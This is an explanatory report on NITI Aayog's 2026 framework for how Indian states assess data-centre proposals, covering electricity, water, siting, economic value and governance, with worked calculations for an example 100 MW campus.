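# NITI Aayog's Data Centre Evaluation Framework for Indian States, October 2026

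## Background: data centres, their resources and who approves them in India

The Data Centre Evaluation Framework recommends how India's state governments should judge proposals for data centres. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released it on 14 October 2026. NITI Aayog advises the Union (national) government and the states but cannot bind them. It wants states to check electricity, water, land, economic value and their own administrative capacity before they approve a project, instead of going by the investment a company announces.

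According to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability*, the framework's checks fall into five pillars: power, water, siting, economic value and governance. Raj (2026) reported in *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* that the release came as competition among states for data-centre investment was growing.

### What a data centre does, and why its size is in megawatts

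A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers used by people elsewhere. When someone in Pune pays a shop by phone or asks a chatbot a question, servers in a data centre process the request and store the record. Some companies own the data centres that run their services, and the industry calls the largest of these companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, hyperscalers. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents out space with power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers.

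Floor area and the number of machines are poor guides to how much a data centre takes from its surroundings. According to *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026), the average rack, the cabinet that holds servers, drew 1 to 3 kilowatts in the early 2000s and now draws around 8. *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025) measures capacity by electrical power because watts are a standard unit, which server counts and processing power lack.

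A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It measures the rate at which a site uses energy, while megawatt-hours measure the energy used over time. A data centre's "capacity" can mean either its IT load, which is the power drawn by servers and network equipment, or its total demand, which also includes cooling, losses in transformers and batteries, and lighting. In Sen's breakdown for an AI-heavy site in India, computing, storage and networking take 67% of the power, cooling takes 25%, and power conversion and other uses take the remaining 8%.

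A data centre mostly cannot postpone its work when the grid runs short, as many factories can, because servers, storage and cooling have to run together. Even a momentary loss of power can shut servers down abruptly, corrupt data and interrupt every service that depends on the site. Operators also promise their tenants a level of uptime by contract and pay penalties when they miss it. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 global survey in which 54% of data centres had outage costs above $100,000 a year, and about 20% above $1 million.

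Cooling has to be as constant as the power supply, because almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Air-cooled chillers use little or no water but more electricity. Cooling towers, which carry heat away by evaporating water, can use less electricity but need a dependable water supply.

When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries take over at once while its diesel generators start up. The people Tripathi and colleagues interviewed regarded diesel as unavoidable for now, although batteries are starting to replace it for short interruptions. Amazon's planned data centre in Thane, near Mumbai, would need 422 MW and has provision for 193 backup diesel generators, according to The Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*.

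### PUE, WUE and CUE

Engineers compare sites with three ratios, each with the energy used by the IT equipment as its denominator. Let I be that energy in kilowatt-hours over a period, usually a year. Over the same period, let T be the total energy the site uses, W the litres of water it uses on site, and C the emissions from its energy use, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

- Power usage effectiveness: PUE = T ÷ I
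- Water usage effectiveness: WUE = W ÷ I, in litres per kilowatt-hour
- Carbon usage effectiveness: CUE = C ÷ I, in kilograms per kilowatt-hour

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers. Sen puts Indian data centres between 1.3 and 1.6. Tripathi and colleagues estimate that cooling a typical 100 MW hyperscale site takes about 2 million litres of water a day. If the 100 MW is IT load and runs at full capacity, the equipment uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so WUE is about 0.83 litres per kilowatt-hour. CUE is PUE multiplied by the emissions from each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At an assumed 0.7 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.4, CUE is 0.98 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of IT use.

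Lower is better for all three ratios, but a low ratio can accompany a very large total, so a campus with an excellent PUE can still overload a substation. PUE also doesn't capture waste inside the servers, because the electricity an idle server uses counts as IT energy. An operator can improve WUE by switching to air-cooled chillers, but this worsens PUE. The ratios are therefore useful mainly when read together. Tripathi and colleagues reviewed the policies of 15 Indian states and found that most set no performance standards of this kind.

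### The example campus

Later calculations use an invented data centre, called the example campus. It has 100 MW of IT load, which its owner builds in four phases of 25 MW, and a PUE of 1.4. Each phase therefore adds 25 × 1.4 = 35 MW of total demand, which reaches 70 MW after the second phase, 105 MW after the third and 140 MW after the fourth. The completed campus would use about 1.23 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran at full load throughout.

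The example is simplified because it treats PUE, which is a ratio of energy over a year, as a ratio of power at any moment. Chillers work harder than average on a May afternoon, so a real campus with an annual PUE of 1.4 would probably peak somewhat above 140 MW.

Sen's rule of thumb assigns half of a site's total power to computing chips and assumes each draws 700 watts, the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. By that rule, the full campus could run 100,000 of these chips. It would need a third of the power of Amazon's Thane site. Its land needs are harder to estimate. Sen allows about an acre per megawatt, which would give the campus some 140 acres, but Amazon plans to fit its 422 MW onto 53 acres.

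### From the transmission line to the site

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current, so less is lost as heat. Each state's transmission utility plans and runs the high-voltage lines and the substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Lines called feeders then carry the power from substations to customers.

The electricity distribution company, or DISCOM, supplies the end users in its area. It signs the supply contract, meters the power, sends the bill and sets the customer's sanctioned load, the maximum power the customer may draw from the grid. For a house or a shop, the DISCOM also owns the last stretch of wire. A 140 MW campus is far too big for an ordinary neighbourhood feeder, so it would normally take its power over a dedicated high-voltage line, as Amazon says it will in Thane. The campus's own substation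 then steps the voltage down again before the power passes through the battery system to the racks.

A third body, the State Load Despatch Centre, is the control room that balances the state's electricity supply and demand. Its operators tell power stations to produce more or less as demand changes, and they can order power cuts in a shortage. While a big data centre is running, they need 140 MW for it at every hour of the day. If a fault makes it switch to its own generators, that demand disappears within moments and the operators have to reduce generation to match.

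This division of labour is why a state can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to serve a campus. Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water* points out that total generation may be adequate while the local substations, feeders and lines are not, and that demand from several campuses planned close together adds up. Developers know about these local limits. In November 2026 the operator CtrlS signed an agreement with the Bihar government for a 150 MW data centre, and Voice&Data's *CtrlS signs Bihar MoU for Rs 10,000 crore AI data centre* describes the location as 100 acres near a 220/400 kilovolt substation, "preferably in or around Patna".

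### What states decide and what the Union decides

India's constitution leaves land and water largely to the states and lets both the central and state governments legislate on electricity. In practice, a developer deals mainly with state and local bodies for land, water, electricity and permits. State agencies allot industrial land, approve changes in land use and allocate water. Local bodies working under state law grant building permits. Most electricity distribution companies (DISCOMs) belong to state governments, and state regulators set the tariffs.

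States also offer incentives. The 15 states reviewed by Tripathi and colleagues support data centres through dedicated or broader industrial policies, with exemptions from electricity duty and stamp duty, capital subsidies and faster approvals. These incentives are now so standard that states compete on the size and duration of their packages. For investors, land acquisition, power costs, eligibility for incentives and approval times can all differ materially between states, according to the International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India*.

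The Union's role is broader but less tied to any single site. It expands the national grid, which moves power between regions, as a minister told Parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). It writes the environmental rules that large construction projects must meet. It controls income tax, and in the 2026 budget it announced a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that use data centres in India. Since 2022, data centres above 5 MW have had "infrastructure status", which gives their owners access to cheaper long-term loans. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) says the Union pays no subsidy for setting up data centres and companies choose their own locations, according to NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW*.

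The Union has not regulated data centres as such. MeitY circulated a draft, *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020), but never brought it into force. Authorities have approved projects under general environmental and building rules, as Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026) explains. On the day NITI Aayog released the framework, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, said a dedicated policy was on its way, but did not say what it would cover or when it would appear.

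India has no data-centre licence, and no single decision requires anyone to check whether the substation, the water source and the subsidy make sense together. Developers typically need up to 30 separate clearances, according to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* (2025). Even if each office does its job properly, a state can still end up with a campus that it cannot supply.

### How much capacity India has

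India's data-centre capacity grew from about 375 megawatts (MW) in 2020 to about 1.5 gigawatts (GW), or 1,500 MW, now, according to a NITI Aayog statement carried in EdexLive's *NITI Aayog framework demands domestic R&D and varsity tie-ups*. The property consultancy JLL counted 1.6 GW in June 2026 and expects 6 GW by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Intelligence-led growth to turn India into 6 GW data centre hub*.

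Those two current figures are close, but partly by coincidence. The official one may be slightly out of date, since Digital India's web page *Data centre capacity in the country has increased from about 375 MW* gives the same 1,500 MW for 2025. The starting figure is also uncertain. MeitY's 2020 draft took its 375 MW from "various estimates", while Tripathi and colleagues use 520 MW for the same year, which would make the growth threefold rather than fourfold.

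Other consultancies' counts for mid-2026 were higher than JLL's. The table compares JLL's count with those of CBRE (from Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2*, 2026), Cushman & Wakefield (from IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June*) and Savills (from Business Standard's *Fresh data centre capacity sees 59% annual growth in Jan-Jun*, 2026).

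| Consultancy | Capacity in mid-2026 | Added January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JLL | 1.6 GW | 85 MW |
| CBRE | just under 1.8 GW (inferred from its forecast of 2 GW by year-end) | about 130 MW |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1,789 MW, top seven markets only | 178 MW |
| Savills | 1.8 GW of IT load | 258 MW |

The totals differ by about an eighth, but the additions differ by a factor of three for the same six months in the same country.

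Different definitions account for some of this. Sen counts the total power a site requires, while Savills counts IT load, so Sen would count the example campus as 140 MW and Savills as 100 MW. Knight Frank, which found 1.6 GW at the end of 2025, covers seven cities and counts only built IT capacity that is available to lease, which may leave out sites that companies build for themselves. Savills includes hyperscale, enterprise and small "edge" sites. Consultancies may also disagree about when a half-filled building starts to count. But scope cannot explain all of the difference, because Cushman & Wakefield looked at seven markets and still found more capacity than JLL found in all of India.

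Forecasts vary more widely. Savills expects over 7 GW by 2030, Tripathi and colleagues quote a range of 4.5 to 6.5 GW for that year, and Sen cites the investment bank Jefferies' projection of 17 GW. Even JLL's forecast of 6 GW would require another 4.4 GW by the end of 2029, or about 630 MW every six months, while the highest half-year figure in the table is 258 MW.

Far more data centre capacity is planned than is under construction. At the end of 2025, Knight Frank counted 322 MW under construction and 8.3 GW in the longer-term pipeline. It divides that pipeline into "committed" projects, which have power and planning permits but no active work on site, and "early-stage" projects, which have land but are still waiting for permits or power. Mumbai, the largest market, had 2.2 GW of early-stage projects and 1.5 GW of committed ones.

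## How the framework came about and what status it has

Before October 2026, the Union government had spent six years drafting plans for data centres without putting a national policy into force. Those plans were mostly about building more data centres, and building them faster. NITI Aayog reused much of them in the framework, but it gave priority to whether a state can supply what a project will need, which the earlier drafts had barely addressed.

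### MeitY's draft of 2020

MeitY wrote *Data Centre Policy 2020* to make India a global data-centre hub. The policy listed the obstacles MeitY saw for the industry: slow and complicated clearances, expensive power, costly finance, too few undersea cable landings, and no published standards or building norms. It did not list scarce water or weak local grids.

MeitY proposed that states set aside land for "pre-provisioned" parks, with plots, cheap power, fibre and clearances already in place. States would also handle approvals through a single window and publish the clearances a project needed, with a deadline for each. The Union would create at least four special economic zones for data centres, design an incentive scheme, and declare data centres an essential service so that they kept running in a crisis. MeitY treated water, like roads, as something states should provide at the parks. It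 also promised minimum standards for buildings, equipment and security, but proposed no check on whether a given place could support a given project.

The draft never took effect, though one of its main proposals, infrastructure status, was adopted separately. The standards took longer, and MeitY's testing and certification directorate was still working on rules for operating and maintaining data centres in December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Data centre certification framework to be tweaked for AI readiness* (2025). AI had meanwhile changed the buildings those rules would cover. Storyboard18 cites industry estimates that an AI data centre needs five times the power of a conventional one and nearly ten times the water.

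### The telecom regulator's readiness index

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) took up the subject on its own initiative in December 2021 and issued its *Recommendations on Regulatory Framework for Promoting Data Economy* (2022) eleven months later. It began by asking the public how fast data centres could grow, what would speed them up, how to attract investors, how to make it easier to do business and how to draw projects to smaller cities. TRAI received 33 comments and nine replies to those comments.

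One of its recommendations was a Data Centre Readiness Index, which the Union government would use to rank the states. According to Indian Bureaucracy's *Recommendations on Regulatory Framework for Promoting Data Economy*, the index would rank states by their suitability for promoting the sector, and TRAI suggested parameters and weights for it. Legality Simplified describes the index more narrowly, as a measure of each state's policy and regulatory environment.

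On either description, a state would have climbed the ranking by becoming a better place to open a data centre, which only partly overlaps with being able to sustain one. TRAI counted land, power, telecom links, IT networks and ease of doing business as the critical attributes of a data centre. The index might well have covered electricity, then, but water was not on the list. TRAI also wanted states to exempt data centres from inspections under the Factories Act and several labour laws, which gives some idea of what it meant by a good regulatory environment.

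The Union does not appear to have published any such ranking since. TRAI left the index's final parameters, weights and marking method to a Data Centre Industry Council, which MeitY had proposed in a 2020 draft policy that it never adopted. The index is easy to confuse with the Digital Communication Readiness Index, which has the same initials but covers matters such as 5G rollout and telecom training. Business Standard's *Govt planning to set up index to track states* reports that the telecom department planned that index at the request of NITI Aayog and the cabinet secretariat.

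### The push for AI investment in 2025

NITI Aayog's own involvement began with promoting investment. On 8 May 2025 its Frontier Tech Hub, which works on emerging technologies, held a workshop for senior state officials, central ministries and industry leaders. The workshop aimed to speed up investment in AI-ready data centres across the states, according to Construction World's *NITI Tech Hub Holds Workshop on Boosting AI Datacentre Investment*. The case for urgency was that India generated nearly 20% of the world's data but had only 3% of global data-centre capacity.

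On the same day, the consultancy Deloitte (2025) announced *Attracting AI Data Centre Infrastructure Investment in India*, a report built around six "key pillars". Deloitte estimated that by 2030 AI could require an additional 45 to 50 million square feet of real estate in India and 40 to 45 terawatt-hours of electricity (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). If the electricity figure is annual, it would be enough to run about 33 to 37 campuses like the example one at full load.

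Deloitte said India had to find these quantities to win the investment, and it saw gaps in infrastructure, talent and policy. TelecomTalk reported that Neha Aggarwal, a partner at the firm, called for more high-performance computing, scalable power and cooling, better networks and a rethink of policy.

MeitY produced a new draft national policy that September. Aryan (2025), in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years*, reported that developers would qualify for the exemption only if they met targets for new capacity, PUE and jobs. These conditions were a step towards tying incentives to results. In 2020, MeitY had left such conditions to a later scheme.

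In the 2025 draft, MeitY also proposed "permanent establishment" status, the tax term for a foreign company's fixed place of business in a country, for any foreign company that operated at least 100 MW of capacity or leased that much from Indian firms. A foreign company that leased the whole example campus would just reach the threshold, if MeitY meant IT load. MeitY wanted to work with the Ministry of Power and the national grid planners on power supply, and an official told Aryan that the draft encouraged small nuclear reactors near data-centre parks. Aryan's account mentions no assessment of water.

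This draft did not become policy either. The ministry reopened consultations on a revised version. According to EY's *India’s data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity*, that version focuses on quicker approvals, capacity outside the big cities and incentives suited to AI. The tax holiday in the 2026 budget went to foreign cloud companies, whereas the draft had offered its exemption to developers.

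### What the states had written in the meantime

In February 2025 the government gave the Rajya Sabha the names of 15 states that had already introduced data-centre policies. They included the established markets of Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Telangana, but also Himachal Pradesh and Chhattisgarh.

A year later Tripathi and colleagues looked at what such policies contained. Their February 2026 white paper, which is on the website of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a research institute in Delhi, reviewed Indian and international literature. They also held semi-structured consultations with 24 data-centre operators, cloud providers, renewable-energy developers, policymakers and subject experts.

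According to CEEW, only five of the 15 states it reviewed had explicit sustainability provisions in their policies. The other ten were trying to attract data centres under policies without such provisions.

The count records only what a policy contains. A state may have a clause on recycled water that nobody enforces, or a strict water department but no such clause. The groups consulted do not include farmers or residents, who would compete with a data centre for water, so the interviews are probably better evidence of how the industry chooses sites than of how data centres affect their neighbours. Still, the survey shows why a common list of checks might be useful, since state policies had multiplied and most of them were about attracting data centres.

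### Who released the framework and who wrote it

NITI Aayog member Abhay Karandikar and chief executive Anurag Jain launched the framework together, according to Hindustan Times' *States asked to assess resources before clearing data centres*. Jain welcomed states' efforts to draw up policies for attracting data centres and said that "nine or 10 states have already shown initial interest". Rediff's *NITI Aayog Calls For Strategic View On Data Centres* (2026) reported this as interest in attracting data centres. But at least 15 states already had policies for doing so, so Jain may have meant interest in the framework itself.

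Reports differ on who wrote the framework. The evidence on its authorship and contents consists of NITI Aayog's public statements and news coverage, some of which quotes the document. *India’s Data Centre Boom* (Gupta, 2026) credits the Ministry of Power, MeitY, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, and Monitor Deloitte, Deloitte's strategy practice. But the same article reproduces a post in which NITI Aayog says it consulted the three government bodies, along with industry. The official statement carried by EdexLive also refers to those bodies' "inputs".

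According to Hindustan Times, whose account best fits the others, the Frontier Tech Hub developed the framework, prepared it with Deloitte India and consulted the three government bodies. The Indian Express also names the Hub as the author. How the Hub and Deloitte divided the writing is not public. Neither NITI Aayog's post nor EdexLive's report of the statement mentions Deloitte.

The list of those consulted does not name the Union ministries responsible for water and for the environment, although much of the framework concerns their work. It also names no state government, although states are the intended users. NITI Aayog may have consulted all of them without listing them, and state officials did attend the 2025 workshop. But a state water department that first learned of the framework from the newspapers would have less reason to treat it as its own.

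### The five pillars

Under the five pillars, NITI Aayog wants states to answer these questions:

- Power and energy: can the grid carry the demand of the entire campus, including later phases?
- Water and cooling: will there be enough water for decades without taking dependable supplies from existing users?
- Siting and environmental sustainability: which places suit data centres, which should states keep them out of, and what would a large campus do to its surroundings?
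- Economic and strategic value: what does the state gain once it has subtracted the support it gives?
- Policy, governance and implementation: which office must do what, by when, and what happens if a company breaks its commitments?

Some ideas apply to all five. Gupta reports that NITI Aayog wants states to plan whole campuses and corridors instead of approving one project at a time, as they do now, and to add capacity only as the infrastructure for it is finished. According to Rediff, a state should identify who must close each gap in readiness and by what date. For the example campus, the state would name the body that must complete a substation upgrade before the second 25 MW phase and record the deadline.

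Much of the framework is not new. The table compares it, as Hindustan Times, Gupta and Raj describe it, with MeitY's 2020 draft.

| Subject | MeitY's draft, 2020 | NITI Aayog's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Parks with services and clearances in place | Data-centre-ready zones, plus "red zones" where states restrict building |
| Power | Uninterrupted supply at low rates | Proof that the grid can carry the load |
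| Water | A service that states provide at the parks | A 20–30-year balance of supply and competing demand |
| Approvals | Single window and a published list of clearances | Single window and a published matrix of clearances, authorities, times and fees |
| Incentives | A scheme to be designed later, with rewards for using Indian equipment | Payments for measured results, including local procurement |

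The reported recommendations keep the zones, the single window and the preference for Indian suppliers. They do not include the promise of cheap power for the industry or essential-service status. The treatment of water has changed the most, from an amenity for the developer to a possible reason for refusing the project.

The comparison with May 2025 is more informative because the same NITI Aayog unit and the same consultancy were involved both times. Power, cooling, land and policy remained central, but in 2025 Deloitte treated them as gaps India should close to attract investors, while in 2026 NITI Aayog asked states to check them before letting a particular investor build. Talent had been treated as a shortage that might deter companies, whereas the framework includes local training among the results for which a state may reward them.

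The 2026 framework includes four elements with no counterpart in what Deloitte and the workshop's organisers stressed in 2025: the water balance, the protection of existing users, the subtraction of subsidies from benefits, and the plan for eventually dismantling a site. It is still a plan for growth, but it puts less emphasis on the national race for capacity and reflects more worry about the obstacles to growth. NITI Aayog still cites Goldman Sachs' projection that worldwide capital spending on AI will reach $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, said in an interview in The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* that countries able to offer clean energy could "capture a large part of the AI value".

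### Advice, and how firm it is

NITI Aayog calls the framework a "decision-support tool". According to The Tribune, NITI Aayog wants states to use the checks to spot shortages early, compare projects on a consistent basis and work out what support a project needs. It also hopes states will compete on the quality of the infrastructure they can offer rather than the size of the investments they announce.

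The document includes a disclaimer that it neither prescribes a uniform approach nor adds a layer of regulation. States can apply its principles "in line with their priorities, resource availability and development objectives", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times. Ghosh told The Indian Express that the aim was "not more regulation, but better decisions". A state may therefore adopt all five pillars, only one, such as power, or none, and developers do not need a certificate from NITI Aayog.

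Some of the recommendations read more like rules. Where a river basin can't spare more fresh water, the framework tells states to "require desalinated water where feasible". Sites above 20 MW are also meant to be ready to cut demand automatically when the grid is short. The Indian Express describes this as "mandatory", while Hindustan Times calls it a recommendation, subject to the grid code. Both can be right, because nothing obliges a state to follow the advice, but a state that did would make the requirement mandatory for developers through its own policy, land allotment or incentive agreement.

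The framework therefore adds no regulation in law, as promised, but it may do so in practice. A state that adopted it in full would want a joint power plan before approval, a water agreement among several departments and regular reports afterwards. NITI Aayog also proposes periodic central audits under MeitY. A developer who already needs some 30 clearances could reasonably call this another layer of regulation. NITI Aayog argues that early checks and a single window would make projects faster and more predictable. That is plausible, since early checks could prevent a finished campus from standing idle without a grid connection, but no state has yet had time to show it.

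### Whether it scores projects

TRAI's index would have had parameters, weights and marks. Raj quotes the NITI Aayog framework as offering "a common set of parameters", and Ghosh speaks of common criteria, but no report mentions a score, pillar weights or a pass mark. A fixed national formula is also unlikely because the framework leaves states freedom. The document could still include a scoring sheet in an annex, or one could come later, since Rediff reports that NITI Aayog sees a role for the central government in providing common standards and templates.

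None of the numbers in the coverage determines an overall result. Extra grid requirements apply to data centres above 20 megawatts. Water should be studied 20 to 30 years ahead, and Gupta says a site should demonstrate room for 10 to 15 years of expansion. The expansion figure is the closest to a pass mark, but it applies to only one check.

The choice of scoring formula could decide whether the example campus passes. Suppose a state gives it 9 out of 10 for power, 3 for water, 7 for siting, 8 for economic value and 8 for governance. With equal weights, the average is 35 ÷ 5 = 7.0. If water counts double, the average falls to 38 ÷ 6, or about 6.3. With a pass mark of 6.5, the campus passes with equal weights and fails when water counts double. If the state also required at least 5 on every pillar, the campus would fail under both weightings.

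There is a good argument for leaving such formulas out, because an average would let a strong result on jobs offset a water shortage. The framework's reported rule that a new allocation should not reduce dependable supply for existing users works as a limit, which no amount of investment can offset. But most of the other checks involve trade-offs, and without weights or thresholds each state has to settle those for itself. Two states could apply the same checks to identical campuses and reach opposite decisions, and a resident or a rejected developer would have no published standard for showing that either decision was wrong.

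## Electricity: matching approved load to the grid that exists

Power is the easiest of the five pillars to test numerically, because a state can compare the megawatts a substation can carry with the megawatts a campus will draw. NITI Aayog wants the developer, the DISCOM and the state transmission utility to make this comparison together in a Power Readiness and Ramp-up Plan before the state approves the project.

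### What goes into the plan

According to The Indian Express, the plan gives the campus's total electricity requirement, its sanctioned load, the power available each year, the grid upgrades needed and the agency responsible for them. According to Gupta, it also includes a year-by-year schedule for bringing new equipment into service. Hindustan Times reports that the total must include future expansion, so the plan for the example campus would show 140 MW even if its owner had so far requested only the 35 MW for the first phase.

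Each party has information the other two need. The developer knows how quickly it expects to fill its halls. The DISCOM knows how much power its existing customers draw and how much it has already promised to others. The transmission utility knows which lines and substations it will build, and when. If they plan separately, a DISCOM can promise power to a campus from a substation that the transmission utility has not budgeted for.

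The plan depends on engineering studies, which Gupta says should cover 33/11 kilovolt (kV) feeders and 132/220/400 kV substations. DISCOMs use the lower voltages to carry power around a town, and the transmission network uses the higher ones. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so an ideal three-phase load of 140 MW draws about 2,450 amperes at 33 kV but 370 at 220 kV. The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so the lower voltage would waste about 44 times as much. Data centres need lines of 132 kV and above, says Jitesh Patil, who heads a DISCOM in Telangana, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026). The small feeders are still relevant because smaller data centres connect to them and the neighbours' feeders may depend on the same substation as the campus.

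The studies Gupta describes would look at four things:

- Transformer loading: how much of each transformer's rated capacity existing customers already use at peak.
- Thermal headroom: how much more current the lines and transformers can carry before they overheat. It shrinks on hot afternoons, when the campus's chillers are working hardest.
- Voltage: whether a big load, or one that jumps, would make the voltage sag or fluctuate for everyone nearby.
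- Contingencies: whether the grid could still serve its customers after losing a line or a transformer.

Allowing for equipment failure can greatly reduce the capacity a substation has free. Suppose the substation near the example campus has two transformers, each able to carry 160 MW, and existing customers draw 90 MW at peak. With both transformers working, it has 320 − 90 = 230 MW free, enough for the whole campus. If one fails, the other has to carry the full load and has only 160 − 90 = 70 MW free. An engineer would therefore put the substation's free capacity at 70 MW.

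### Enough generation, too little local capacity

NITI Aayog member Abhay Karandikar said at the framework's launch that data centres use about 0.5% of India's electricity and may use 1 to 2% in the coming decade or so, according to Mint's *India’s data centres may consume up to 2% of electricity*. Few grid planners would worry about this load if it were spread evenly across the country.

India's data centres are concentrated in two cities. Mumbai has 54% of national capacity and Chennai 18%, according to figures from the brokerage JM Financial cited in *Why Data Centres Are Charting An Off-Grid Path To Power Themselves* (Naidu, 2026). A new solar park in Rajasthan does not relieve a full substation in Navi Mumbai. Developers there have reported waits of 18 to 36 months for dedicated substations of 100 MW and more, according to *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* in the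 Deccan Chronicle. Raman Chopra, who wrote the article, is chief executive of Caparo Power and argues for on-site generation, so he has a reason to stress the wait.

Officials have discussed steering data centres away from cities to avoid congested transmission lines, according to The Indian Express' *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW load by 2031-32*.

Even a local power surplus may not be reliable enough for a data centre. Pridhvitej Immadi, who heads one of Andhra Pradesh's DISCOMs, told ThePrint that the state was "power adequate" and supplied homes and industry for 23 hours and 40 minutes a day. That is decent service for most customers, but the missing 20 minutes a day would leave a data centre on batteries and diesel for about 120 hours a year. A dedicated high-voltage line should be more reliable than this average, which is one reason developers want one.

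### Adding load only when the grid is ready

NITI Aayog's central rule for power is that a DISCOM should sanction more load only after the grid upgrade needed to supply it is in service. An upgrade that the transmission utility has only announced, funded or half built doesn't count. Gupta reports that load increases should also depend on technical and payment milestones agreed in advance.

With 70 MW free, the DISCOM can sanction two phases of the example campus. The third would take demand to 105 MW, so it has to wait for the upgrade.

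The owner might try to avoid the wait by bringing some of its own power. NITI Aayog would let the DISCOM subtract this from the campus's demand to get its net grid draw, which the state would record at each stage of expansion. Renewables and batteries would reduce the figure only once they had approval and were running, connected and metered. Suppose the owner installs a supply that reliably provides 30 MW at all hours:

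| Phases running | Total demand | Net draw with 30 MW of firm supply | Fits within 70 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 MW | 5 MW | Yes |
| Two | 70 MW | 40 MW | Yes |
| Three | 105 MW | 75 MW | No |
| Four | 140 MW | 110 MW | No |

Even with the firm supply, the third phase is 5 MW over the limit, so the owner still has to wait. If the supply existed only as a signed contract, the DISCOM would count the full 105 MW.

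The second phase also has less spare capacity than the table implies, because two full phases would probably need a little more than 70 MW on the hottest afternoons. On those days, the owner would have to keep some servers idle or use its own power supply.

A firm 30 MW supply has to run around the clock, delivering 720 megawatt-hours a day. A solar plant that averages a quarter of its rated output would have to be rated at 120 MW to produce that much, before battery losses. It would also need a battery of around 480 megawatt-hours to cover the 16 hours or so when the sun is low or down, and it would still fall short during a cloudy week.

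The location of the supply matters as much as its size. Sharad Sanghi, who founded the data-centre company NetMagic, told Naidu's publication that the Japanese group NTT feeds energy from its own solar and wind plants into the grid and takes it back at its data centres. This can make a data centre's electricity greener, but the power still arrives through the same local transformer. In the example, 30 MW from a distant wind farm would leave the net draw at the substation at 105 MW. To reduce that draw, the plant or battery has to be on the campus's side of the meter.

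The rule protects other customers from broken promises and keeps the developer from completing a building it can't switch on. But waiting for the grid can cost the developer revenue. Chopra cites estimates that American AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year in gross hosting revenue. If an Indian campus earned the same, a generous assumption, a year's delay to one 25 MW phase would cost it $250 million to $300 million in revenue. So the rule works well only if the transmission utility meets its deadlines. The coverage describes schedules and responsible agencies but no compensation for a developer when a public utility is late.

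### Who pays for the upgrade

The Indian Express reports that the developer pays for anything built exclusively for its project, such as the line from the substation to the campus, while those who benefit from a shared upgrade split its cost. Gupta adds that the split should reflect each beneficiary's load, and that states should separate upgrades made for data centres from the normal growth of the network.

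Suppose the transmission utility plans a shared upgrade that adds 400 MW and costs 200 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). If the example campus counts for 140 MW of that capacity, its share is 140 ÷ 400 × 200 = 70 crore rupees. It would also pay for its dedicated line.

A developer could dispute the 140, arguing that the old grid already had room for the first two phases, so the campus needs only 70 MW from the upgrade and owes 35 crore. The DISCOM could reply that the campus has used up spare capacity that other customers could have used. Both positions are reasonable, and "according to load" could mean either. A state would have to settle the method, presumably with its electricity regulator, before anyone signed.

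Unused capacity is a harder problem. If the campus and a few other customers use 200 MW of the upgrade, the remaining 200 MW still cost 100 crore. Unless someone has committed to pay, the utility will probably recover the money through everybody's bills. On the day the framework was released, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told an audience that data centres in some countries had left consumers paying more for electricity. "We don't want to get into that," he said. Chopra points to a remedy that American utilities are adopting, making large customers commit to a minimum payment whether or not they use the power. Payment milestones could do the same job in India if states set them before the utility orders the transformers.

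For a big developer, 70 crore rupees is small compared with the revenue it could lose to a delay. That suggests many developers would accept NITI Aayog's cost rule with little resistance, and that disputes will be about dates.

### Turning demand down

NITI Aayog also wants data centres above 20 MW to be ready for automated demand response and to link their systems with the State Load Despatch Centre. Demand response means that customers use less electricity when the grid is short, so operators do not have to find more supply or cut people off. In the automated version, the site's equipment reduces its draw when it receives a signal from the control room.

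The reduction can come from computing, cooling or on-site power. An operator can pause the training of an AI model or postpone a backup, but it can't postpone payments or phone calls. A colocation company has even less freedom, because its tenants own the servers. A site can also reduce its cooling load a little, for a short time, by letting its halls warm by a few degrees or chilling water in advance. Or it can keep everything running and switch part of its load to batteries or generators, which has the same effect on the grid.

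Chopra proposes that data centres shed 10 to 15% of their load at the evening peak, or 14 to 21 MW for the full example campus. This timing is difficult because people's use of social media peaks between 8 and 10 pm, when solar plants have stopped producing, a power-sector analyst told Naidu. Much of the reduction would therefore have to come from storage. Replacing 21 MW for four hours would take 84 megawatt-hours, while a typical backup battery can supply a campus for only a few minutes.

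The campus could afford the batteries. Battery storage now costs around 4 rupees per kilowatt-hour, down from 10 in 2023, according to power secretary Pankaj Agarwal in Financial Express' *Customised power policy likely for data centres, green hydrogen units*. At that price, storing 84 megawatt-hours every evening would cost about 12 crore rupees a year. That is about 1 percent of the campus's electricity bill, which would be above 1,200 crore if the campus ran at full load and paid the 10 to 12 rupees per kilowatt-hour that Naidu's article gives for data centres. However, the experts Financial Express interviewed worried about the upfront investment and the added complexity.

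Newspapers differ on whether the framework makes this readiness "mandatory" or only recommends it, and none quotes the relevant sentence. Either way, developers would be bound by the requirement only in states that adopted it.
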